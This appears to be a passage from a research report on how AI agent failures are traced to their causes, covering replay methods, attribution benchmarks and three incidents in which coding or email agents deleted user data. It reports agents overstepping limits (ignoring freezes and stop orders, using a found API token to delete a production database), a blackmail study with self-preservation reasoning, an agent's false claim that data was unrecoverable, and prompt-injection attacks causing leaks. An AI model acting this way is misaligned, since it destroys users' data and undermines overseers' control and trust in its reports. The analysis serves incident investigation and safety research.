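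*Repair or Resample?* (2026) presents SymTrace, which records systems of several agents in a similar way. It saves the model's replies and the tools' results, as well as how the events depended on one another and the settings needed to restart the system. This helps when one agent's mistake passes through several others before it causes harm.

Other systems replay agents for reasons unrelated to attribution. *AgentReplay* (2026) repeats recorded runs token by token to compare the speed of different servers, without having the agent choose its actions again. The system in *Good to Go* (2026) records a successful series of tool calls and reuses it to save money on routine tasks. Neither can show what an agent would have done under different conditions. Among the methods that do change a run and continue it, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reported how well its replays matched the original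 run.

### Why identical prompts give different outputs

A model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even with its temperature set to zero. That setting makes it choose the most probable token every time, so in theory the output should always be the same. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported 80 different answers among the 1,000 that an open model gave at temperature zero to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

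The answers differed because the server's workload varied. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. These differences sometimes change which token is most probable, and every later token is then based on different text. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. However, a test workload that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version.

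*LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56 per cent drop in a server's throughput when a single request in a batch had to give identical results on every run, because the whole batch had to use the slower calculations. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time to rule out any effect from other users, but outputs still diverged when the server reused stored calculations from earlier text. Fixing the random seed does not prevent such differences, because a seed controls the random choice among tokens but not the arithmetic behind their probabilities (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

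An outside investigator usually has no control over the server that runs the model. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, none of four repeated calls gave the same output, whereas all 34 did on a server they controlled. Four calls are too few to estimate how often outputs differ on hosted models, but they show that an investigator can't assume using the same seed will reproduce an output.

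Most attributions do not need replays with identical outputs. To estimate how much the stranger's message raised the chance of a leak, investigators only need replays that leak about as often as the original agent would have under the same conditions. Exact reproduction matters when they want to know what would have happened in one particular run with every chance event held the same.

### How a replay can mislead

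An investigator can't let 100 replays send real emails, so the replayed agent needs simulated tools, and poor simulations distort the results. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied this problem at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took the openings of real conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. Their largest error was to underestimate, by a factor of 21, how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real one rather than from the choice of conversations.

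For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses. A third model, acting as judge, compared real and simulated runs and tried to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated run only 11.6 per cent of the time. They then gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. That raised the figure to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected if the judge could not tell the runs apart. An investigator with good records could supply much of the same material. Realism also keeps a model from behaving as if it were being tested. A detector classed about 5 per cent of both real and replayed ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9 per cent of runs from conventional evaluations.

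Editing an agent's reasoning can have little effect because the new text differs from what the model would write. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four reasoning models in a scenario where a model can blackmail a man by threatening to reveal his affair. They tried to prevent the blackmail by adding sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. Sentences they wrote themselves, or took from other models or contexts, had little effect. They then had the model generate many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning, which had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. So even if a handwritten edit makes no difference, the idea it expresses may still matter.

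Models can also restore an idea after an investigator deletes it, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. Removing statements about self-preservation took about one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail, so the model's stated motive probably didn't drive that decision. An investigator could use this method to test whether an agent's apparent reason for a harmful act influenced the act.

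Deleting planted text can also leave its influence in the agent's earlier reasoning. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and selected cases where the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied growing portions of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. So if the mailbox agent has already reasoned about the stranger's message, a replay that deletes only the message will underestimate the message's effect.

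An influence can also persist through the agent's environment. Suppose an injection led an agent to delete a file early in a task. If the investigator removes the injection from the history but does not restore the file, the file is missing and nothing in the agent's history explains why. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, this measures only the effect of what the agent reads from then on. To measure the full effect of the injection, the investigator must branch before the deletion.

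To find the step that led to a harmful outcome, an investigator can rerun the agent from each step in turn without changing anything. Suppose the mailbox agent leaks the contracts in 60 of 100 replays that start before it reads the message, but in all 100 that start after it has written a plan to forward them. Replays from an irrelevant earlier step, such as sorting newsletters, also produce about 60 leaks because the agent can still refuse later, so that step wrongly looks like a cause. *Causal Agent Replay* avoids this by choosing the latest step from which a fresh decision still significantly lowers the chance of harm, which here is the step where the agent wrote the plan. The result depends somewhat on the number of replays, since a larger sample can make a small effect at a later step significant. The method also doesn't show why the agent made the decision, so the investigator still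 has to test the effect of what the agent had read by then.

Rerunning an agent is hardest when the original model is no longer available, because a substitute may resist an attack that worked on the original. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes attempts to reproduce known security failures with other models. Twelve of the replications rebuilt injection attacks, including EchoLeak, that had targeted real products. They caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions across five models, even though the planted text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with logs. In a retest of eight of the attacks, GPT-4.1-mini reproduced five, while the five main models reproduced between none and four.

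Where replay is impossible or too expensive, researchers often use a model to estimate the result instead. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) propose using a model to judge from the transcript whether correcting a particular step would have prevented the failure.

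## Benchmarks that ask which step went wrong

Having a model read a transcript and name the failing step takes far less compute than running hundreds of replays, but investigators need to know how often the model is right. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are collections of failed runs in which people or software have already labelled the failing step. Most of the runs come from multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles, such as planner, web browser and programmer, work on one task and pass messages to one another. The typical failure is a wrong answer to a question, which is much less serious than a leak but must also be traced to its source.

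### Who&When

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the best-known of these benchmarks, which is built from 184 logs of failed runs. The agents in these runs were answering questions from two public tests that require web research and multi-step reasoning. For 126 of the logs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a new team of agents for each question. These logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system of five hand-designed agents, and have up to 130 steps.

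Three experts each labelled a third of the logs. For each log, they named the agent most responsible, the step where it went wrong and the reason, and marked any label they doubted. They doubted between 15 and 30 per cent of their labels. The three discussed these cases until they all agreed, and then each checked another's work. The process took about 84 hours, or roughly 27 minutes per log.

The experts were looking for what Zhang and colleagues call the decisive error. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if a run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace the mistaken action of agent *i* at step *t* with a correct one, keep the earlier steps, and adjust the later ones to follow correctly from the change. If the new run, *τ*<sup>(*i*,*t*)</sup>, succeeds, the mistake was decisive. When several mistakes qualify, the earliest gets the label:

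decisive step = min { *t* : *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*<sup>(*i*,*t*)</sup>) = 0 }

This is a but-for test for steps, but the experts applied it by judgment, without rerunning anything. The definition also favours early mistakes because it assumes that everything after the correction goes right, which makes almost any early slip look decisive.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of asking a model to find the mistake. In the "all at once" method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In "step by step", it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges mistaken. In "binary search", it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats the process on that half until one step remains. The table averages GPT-4o's accuracy over both kinds of log, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

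| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's abstract reports best accuracies of 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2 per cent for identifying the failing step, but these come from different methods. Reading the whole log helps a model compare the agents, but the model can miss details that it would find by reading the log in small pieces. In logs of more than about 90 steps, all three methods found almost none of the failing steps.

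The answers were still useful for narrowing the search for an error. On the Magentic-One logs, the all-at-once method chose a step within five steps of the labelled one 43 per cent of the time. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made the largest number of decisive errors. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve, but it would not be enough to establish what caused any single failure.

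### Fuller records and the last chance to recover

Some of the errors arose because Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the prompt it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21 per cent of its cases. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, appeared in April 2026 and contains 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and the coding agent SWE-Agent, with every agent's full input, the system's configuration and a working copy of the system.

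The best method that used only the records was an agent that searched the transcript for relevant passages. It named the right agent in 66 per cent of runs and the right step in 30 per cent. Without the inputs and configuration, these figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent. When the agent could also rerun the system to check its suspicions, its step accuracy rose from 30 to 33 per cent. Complete records therefore helped much more than replay, although the replays checked only single steps that the agent already suspected.

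TraceElephant also defines the failing step differently, as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that invents a fact and a second agent that should have caught it. The same pattern could occur if a team of agents handled the office manager's email:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Tells the lookup agent to find a colleague's address |
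| 2 | Lookup agent | Guesses the address without opening the directory |
| 3 | Writer | Drafts an email to that address and attaches the contracts |
| 4 | Checker | Should compare the address with the directory, but approves it unread |
| 5 | Sender | Sends the email to a stranger |

Correcting either step 2 or step 4 would have prevented the leak. Who&When's rule selects step 2 because it came first, while TraceElephant's selects step 4 because the team could still have recovered until the checker failed to do its job. The answer "step 2" would be right on Who&When and wrong on TraceElephant, so scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

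Taken literally, the second definition would often select an even later step, because the sender might have noticed the strange address and an agent that acts partly at random nearly always has some chance of recovering. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by asking which agent was explicitly responsible for catching the mistake. This is sensible, but it makes the label partly a judgment about duty, and the experts did not always agree. Their first independent step labels had an agreement score of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

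Replay can show how much each step contributed. Suppose the contracts leak in 2 per cent of replays that start before step 2, 30 per cent of those that start after it, and all of those that start after step 4. Then the guess made a leak much more likely, and the missed check made it certain. Repairing the lookup agent would prevent this kind of mistake, while a repaired checker would also catch wrong addresses from other sources.

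Some failures have no single step whose correction would be enough. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a Magentic-One run that had to find the missing character in a program in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 8 the web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators, and at step 9 the coordinating agent passed them on unchecked. At step 12 another agent made up a solution from them. Wang and colleagues judge that correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped without fully fixing the answer, so they blame step 12, whose correction helps most.

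*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and argues that models look bad at attribution largely because benchmarks accept only one answer. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, uses attributions from several experts. The criticism is fair for runs like these, where two answers are defensible. But it probably doesn't explain all the errors on Who&When, where the all-at-once method was wrong on more than half of the Magentic-One logs even with the five-step allowance.

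### Labels from replays and artificial errors

Labelling by hand is too slow to produce the thousands of examples needed to train a specialised model. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2025) automates the labelling in two ways. For a failed run, a model that is given the correct answer proposes a small correction to each step in turn, and the system reruns from there. The first step whose correction leads to success is labelled as the error. For a successful run, software corrupts a randomly chosen step and keeps the result if the run now fails, so the position of the error is known in advance. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled runs, which the team used to train a small model to find failing steps.

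The replay labels have two weaknesses. The procedure tries one correction per step and stops at the first success, so a rerun that succeeds by luck can put the label too early. The model proposing corrections also has the answer. It is instructed not to reveal the full solution, but even a hint could make a run succeed and make a harmless step look decisive.

Inserting an error into a successful run gives firmer evidence of cause, because the run succeeded without the error. Who&When Pro uses this method. According to *ReCast* (2026), it contains 12,326 failed runs and keeps only errors that turned a success into a failure. However, an inserted error can look different from a natural one.

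*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, October 2026) demonstrated this with 311 Who&When Pro runs of an agent that plays text games. A simple word-frequency classifier that scored each step on its own found the inserted error in every run, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found it in 59 per cent. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped right after the error, which was another clue left by the insertion method.

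Models trained on these labels learned to rely on that clue. They scored at least 99.7 per cent, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Scores for models without this training fell by at most 9 points.

Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes artificial errors with natural ones. There, a word classifier and GPT-4.1 tied at 50.3 per cent overall, but their strengths were opposite:

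| Method | Artificial errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

Part of this difference may come from the tasks, since all the coding failures in the test were artificial. But an investigator of a real incident needs a tool that works on natural errors, and a high score on artificial ones is weak evidence that it will. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports a trained model that found the failing step in 63 per cent of runs from AgenTracer's dataset, compared with 22 per cent for AgenTracer itself. The same caution applies to this result, because that dataset also includes artificial errors.

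### Scores on Who&When in late 2026

The failures in Who&When occurred naturally, so it is a useful test of progress despite its small size. The table shows how often different methods found the labelled step. The short logs come from CaptainAgent and the long ones from Magentic-One.

| Date | Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| May 2025 | Step by step, GPT-4o | 15.3% | 8.8% |
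| September 2025 | AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| September 2026 | DCFA, given the correct answer | 53.2% | 24.1% |
| October 2026 | Error propagation, GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| October 2026 | Direct prompt, best recent model | 52.4% | 39.3% |

Liao and colleagues' error-propagation method starts at the wrong answer and traces back through the information each step used. It then works forward to mark where errors arose, spread or were corrected, and separately looks for loops in which agents repeated themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, from which a model picks the decisive one. Tracing how errors spread is essential, because when only the loops supplied candidates, the method found the right step in fewer than 2 per cent of the long logs.

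The last row comes from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the short logs and Claude Opus 4.8 on the long ones. Both roughly matched or beat far more elaborate methods that ran on older models, so better models probably account for much of the progress since 2025. The best scores for naming the agent were 82 per cent on the long logs, by Claude Opus 5, and about 69 per cent on the short ones, by an earlier method that Liao and colleagues list.

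These rankings are uncertain because they rest on few logs. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long logs, on which 39.3 per cent means 11 correct answers, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Liao and colleagues' lead over the previous best method on the long logs is 2 logs out of 58. The safest conclusion is that the best methods find the labelled step in about half of short runs and a third of long ones.

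Zheng and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise the failing step. On the short logs, a small Qwen model identified the right step 14 per cent of the time with the best prompt, while a probe on the same model found it 48 per cent of the time. They conclude that models encode more about the failure than their answers show. They also strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that locate the step and the parts that write the answer, which raised the model's own accuracy to 30 per cent.

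But the probe learned from labelled examples, while the prompted model had none, so some of the gap may exist because the probe learned to predict what the three experts would mark. The improvement in the model's own answers is stronger evidence that the model had information it wasn't using, although the researchers also used labelled examples to choose which parts to connect.

### How much failure is due to system design

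Other researchers count types of failure across many runs. The most widely used list is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which sorts 14 types of failure into three groups. Cemri, Pan and colleagues developed it by reading 150 runs closely and applied it to more than 1,600 from seven multi-agent frameworks. A language model assigned the labels across the full set, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the groups' shares as 44.2 per cent for system design, 32.3 per cent for "inter-agent misalignment" (poor coordination) and 23.5 per cent for checking the result.

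MAST classifies what went wrong in a run, and the same behaviour can come from a weak model or a badly designed scaffold. The 44 per cent of failures in its system design group is therefore not a measure of how many the scaffold caused. More than half of the group consists of agents ignoring explicit instructions (11.8 per cent of all failures) or not recognising when the task is finished (12.4 per cent), and a better model might avoid both. Cemri and colleagues still argue that better models alone won't be enough. In a passage quoted by *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they compare multi-agent systems to organisations of capable people that fail because of a flawed structure.

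Running the same model in different scaffolds tests this more directly, and the results vary. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) examined 6,028 transcripts from three leading models, each run in its developer's own scaffold and in a common one. Wrong facts, faulty algorithms and code that failed hidden tests dominated in both, which suggests that the models' abilities were the main limit. However, the study chose hard tasks that these models had failed, which makes limits of ability more likely to appear.

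*It's Not the Capability* (2026) found the opposite with easier tasks and more demanding scaffolds. Two capable models understood the tasks but failed 26 times in these scaffolds, 25 of them because the model broke the required output format, usually by adding explanations. The split between model and scaffold failures therefore depends on how hard the tasks are and how demanding the scaffold is, so no single percentage applies in general.

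### A step is not a kind of cause

Most of these benchmarks label a failure with a step or an agent, which doesn't show whether the cause was an attack, a model error or a scaffolding fault. If the mailbox agent forwards the contracts because of a stranger's message, Who&When's format would name the agent and the step where it complied. The label could be identical if the agent had picked the wrong recipient unprompted. The label can't name the stranger, who is not one of the agents, and it can't name a broken address tool unless the benchmark counts the tool as a component.

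Classifying a failure by type doesn't always reveal its cause. *LumiMAS* (2025), which studies both attacks and hallucinations, matches them to MAST's failure categories. It links "task derailment", in which an agent drifts from its goal, to prompt injection, poisoned memory and hallucination. An investigator who knows only that an agent was derailed therefore can't tell whether the cause was an attack or a model error.

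No dataset released by late 2026 appears to label injected, model and scaffold failures together. The closest efforts each leave something out:

| Work | Attacks | Model errors | Scaffolding faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| LumiMAS | Yes | Hallucination | Not a separate class |
| Co-Harness | No | Yes | Yes |
| When Agentic Executions Fail | No | No | Yes |

*Co-Harness* (2026) is a training method in which a model attributes each failure either to one of five scaffold problems, such as an ambiguous prompt or a badly specified tool, or to "agent error". It has no label for injections, so a failure caused by one would have to go under one of the existing labels. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) inserts operational faults, such as unreachable tools, corrupted responses and bypassed guardrails, and labels each by type and affected component. It deliberately excludes reasoning errors. In August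 2026, Huo and colleagues found no unified list of faults that covered tools, memory, communication between agents and security.

Researchers could build the missing dataset by running the same tasks with hostile text in some runs, scaffold faults in others and both in a third group, then using replay to check which factors affected the outcome. Xu and Gao's results suggest that a model could score well on such a dataset just by recognising signs that the text or fault had been inserted. To prevent this, the dataset would also need natural model errors, including some in runs where suspicious text was present but had no effect.

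## Deleted databases and a deleted inbox: failures with no attacker

In three widely reported incidents in 2025 and 2026, an agent deleted data that its user wanted to keep. Nobody has reported planted text in any of them, so the most likely causes are model error and scaffolding faults. The public evidence is mostly the users' posts and screenshots and the companies' replies, which conflict on several points.

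### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit is a platform where people build software by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building a web app there around a database of business contacts. According to the Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, the app, the database and the agent all ran inside Replit, so one company controlled nearly everything an investigator would want to examine.

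Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which Fortune (2025) describes as a measure to prevent any change to production systems, the live ones customers use. The agent deleted the production database anyway. Dhaka Stream reports that the lost records covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page dates the deletion to 18 July, but in a post that day, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, Lemkin placed it at the end of 17 July.

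The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, which the software did not enforce. In the same post, Lemkin complained that the agent was "constantly ignoring code freezes". A separate directive told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", and SFist (2025) reports that the agent admitted to disregarding it. The agent could therefore still read the directive, or something that repeated it, when it answered. It could probably also read it when it deleted the data, but only the prompt from that step would confirm this.

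The deletion was possible because an agent doing development work could also write to the production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible". The company then separated development databases from production ones. Masad also acknowledged the problem of the agent making changes during a freeze.

Afterwards the agent called its action a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". It also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data.

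The popular claim that the agent faked data to hide the deletion is doubtful. Arthur writes in *A year of AI-agent incidents. The model is rarely the bug* that the agent generated about 4,000 fake user records to cover the damage when confronted. But Tom's Hardware lists "making up fake data" among Lemkin's complaints from before the deletion. Inventing data to hide a deletion would suggest a misaligned model, but the agent can't have had that purpose if it invented the data earlier.

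The evidence best supports a model error that led to data loss because of a scaffolding fault. It doesn't show whether the error was an honest mistake. To determine that, an investigator would need the agent's reasoning just before the first destructive command and the tool results it had just read. For example, the deletion would look much less reckless if a tool had wrongly reported that the database was already empty.

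### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main email inbox. The agent ran on her Mac mini, and she could message it from her phone. She asked it to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails from the main inbox, although TechBriefly (2026) reports that it had performed well for weeks on a small test inbox.

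Willison describes Yue's screenshots, which show four messages in four minutes. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent to describe what it was doing, and by 6:03 she was writing "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the computer and killed the agent's processes. TechBriefly says she lost more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails.

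Yue said that her main inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction as a result. The agent's history begins with her request and then fills up with the emails it reads. The summary that replaces this history might say that the user wants to clear out old mail and that certain messages qualify, but omit that she must approve deletions first. The model would then have no reason to wait for approval at the next step, and a person who read the same prompt might start deleting too.

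If that happened, the main cause was a scaffolding fault. The model may also be partly at fault, because scaffolds often have a model write the summary. But the fix would still be in the scaffold, which could copy the user's instructions word for word into every new prompt. The published accounts describe only a smaller version of this fix. According to 3DTested, after apologising, the agent edited MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction.

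The evidence for compaction is the contrast between the two inboxes, which is suggestive but weak because the main inbox was not only larger but also had different contents. CoClaw, a site about OpenClaw, points out that nothing in the public record independently confirms that compaction removed the instruction. When someone suggested that other instructions might have told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find, but added, "Maybe I missed something" (quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). A leftover instruction would also be a scaffolding fault, but protecting instructions from compaction would not fix it.

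Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop. Her messages were new, so an earlier summary couldn't have dropped them. The scaffold may have held them back while a command was running, or the model may have read them and continued. A command that loops can also keep deleting without any further decision by the model. The screenshots would look the same in all three cases.

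The permission problem is clearer, because the agent could delete mail without approval and the requirement to wait was only in its prompt. An attack is possible, since the agent was reading text written by other people. But it is unlikely, because the agent's commands fit a clean-up of old mail and there is no sign that anyone stood to gain from them.

An investigator with the summary could check whether it still contained Yue's condition. If it did, compaction did not cause the first deletion. If it didn't, the investigator could replay the agent from the summary with and without the missing sentence. For the ignored messages, the investigator would need the prompts from 6:00 to 6:03 and each command's start and finish times.

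### PocketOS and Railway

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The fullest account of what followed is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

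The agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It found an API token, which works as a password for programs, in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send Railway a single deletion command. The volume held the production database, and Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

The project's own rules forbade the agent from guessing, and Cursor's system prompt prohibited it from running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Cursor's rule did not literally cover this deletion, which went through Railway's API rather than Git, a tool for tracking versions of code. But the rule's intention is plain enough, and the agent itself later described deleting a database as far worse than the commands covered by the rule.

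The model could probably still see these rules. Arthur says Cursor's summarisation had reduced them to a paraphrase that no longer constrained the agent, but offers no evidence, and Crane never mentions summarisation. The agent later quoted the rules in wording that Crane found consistent with Cursor's documented prompt and the project's rules. This counts against Arthur's explanation, although the scaffold could have reloaded the rules before the agent quoted them.

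Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's permissions could have been narrower. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could delete anything. He wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do everything. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. A token that worked only in staging would have prevented the loss. But the project tokens he describes limit where a program can act, not which operations it can perform, so one for the production environment might still have allowed the deletion.

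Railway's API also carried out deletions immediately, while its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo them. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that API deletions now have the same delay. The company also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how customers create tokens. Published accounts describe no change by Cursor.

Crane published his post about 30 hours after the deletion, when he believed the newest usable backup was three months old. But Railway held other backups offsite, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive and Crane getting in touch. Early accounts of an incident can therefore be wrong about the damage as well as the cause, even when the author is honest and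 well placed to know.

A model error is better supported here than in either of the other incidents. Nobody asked the agent to delete anything or to look for credentials outside its task, and it did both. The token's wide powers and the immediate deletion made the damage much worse. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only", which would make it an honest mistake about the volume. To check this, an investigator would need the reasoning the agent wrote before the command and any output from Railway's system about the volume. The guess was careless if the agent had seen only an identifier, and the explanation is false if the output had clearly named the volume as production.

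### Why a confession is weak evidence

All three agents admitted fault when their users confronted them. Crane presented his agent's answer as "the agent on the record, in writing". But an agent's confession is new text that the model generates on request, like any other answer. The model can read the transcript, but it has no dependable memory of why it chose the command. If the transcript doesn't give the reason, the model has to infer one, much as an outside reader would.

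The question put to an agent can supply much of its answer. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze". The question already contained the accusation and the rule the agent had broken. A person might reply to such a question that they had "panicked", so the agent's use of the word is poor evidence that anything like panic occurred in the model.

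Replit's agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. The Stack found that Replit's own quick-start guide described the feature as covering database changes. Had Lemkin accepted the agent's answer, he might have given up on data that he could restore. This error doesn't prove that the agent's account of its motives was also false, since a model may lack information about what a platform can restore. But it shows that the agent would make confident claims without the information to support them, and its account of its motives can't be checked with a simple test, as the rollback claim could.

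Agents seem to confess whatever the cause of the failure. Yue's agent admitted breaking her instruction even though, by her account, the instruction had disappeared from its prompt before it acted. Crane's agent made a similar admission when its rules had probably been in its context all along. Since a confession is about equally likely whichever cause is true, by Bayes' rule it should barely change an investigator's estimate of the cause.

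An agent's confession can still provide leads. An investigator can compare the commands it lists with the log, and the rules it quotes with the prompt. Checking its claims about motive requires something written before the act, or a replay. Asking a different model to explain the agent's actions from the same transcript could also help. If that explanation matches the confession, the confession probably adds nothing to the transcript.

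### Is the model rarely the bug?

In an essay on such incidents, Arthur argues that the model gets the headlines but is "most rarely the actual bug". Arthur traces each of nine cases from December 2023 to April 2026, including Replit and PocketOS, to ordinary engineering faults, such as a broad permission or a missing test. Arthur attributes the Replit incident entirely to the agent having write access to production.

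The choice of cases understates how often the model is at fault. One case is an expired security certificate that took a monitoring service offline. Another is a software update that produced badly formatted tool descriptions, which the model providers rejected before they reached a model. No model made a decision in either case, so neither helps measure how often models make bad ones. Replit and PocketOS are the only two of the nine cases in which an agent destroyed data.

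The best reply for those two is that a missing safeguard explains how the harm was possible but doesn't explain why the model chose the act. Crane's token was in its file with the same powers before the agent found it, and nobody had used it to delete the database. A narrower token would have blocked this deletion, but the agent would still have responded to an obstacle by searching unrelated files for credentials. Even with less power, it might have done some other damage.

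Crane's post mentions an earlier Cursor case that illustrates the difference. In December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a "critical bug" in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent. The bug explains why the commands could run, but not why the model issued them straight after acknowledging an order not to.

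Arthur's argument about what to fix is stronger. Every case on the list had a remedy that did not require a better model, and such remedies can be very effective. If a model made a choice like the one at PocketOS once in 10,000 tasks, it would delete about 100 databases over a million tasks. Training that halved the error rate would still leave about 50 deletions, while a 48-hour delay on deletions would let the owners recover nearly all 100 databases if they noticed in time. The delay would not stop an agent from leaking data.

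As a claim about causes, though, "the model is rarely the bug" fails for Replit and PocketOS, where the model's choice and the missing safeguard were probably both necessary. It may hold for Yue's inbox, which is not on Arthur's list, if she is right about compaction. To test how much the model mattered at PocketOS, an investigator could run several models in a simulated copy of the staging task, with access to the same token, and count how often each one deleted the volume. If the rates were similar, Arthur's emphasis on the model's surroundings would be much more plausible.

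### Faults in the serving system and the product

Faults can also arise in parts of the system that can't be seen from the user's request or the model's answer, as happened when Claude's answers got worse in 2025 and again in 2026. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) covers faults in the servers that run the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers changes to the product built around the models.

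| Introduced | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Requests went to servers set up for much longer prompts | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 |
| 25 August 2025 | Wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code |
| 25–26 August 2025 | A change exposed a bug in the software that prepares models for those chips | The most probable token sometimes dropped out |
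| 4 March 2026 | Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| 26 March 2026 | A caching bug repeatedly discarded earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| 16 April 2026 | A new prompt instruction limited the length of answers | A 3 per cent drop on one evaluation |

The location of the problems in 2025 was an important clue to their cause. Anthropic serves the same models on three kinds of chip, and customers can also reach them through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. The two faults on TPU servers did not affect those outside platforms. A flaw in the trained model should have appeared wherever the model ran, so the pattern suggested that the servers were at fault. Engineers then reversed the suspect changes, in effect testing on live traffic whether the problems would occur without them.

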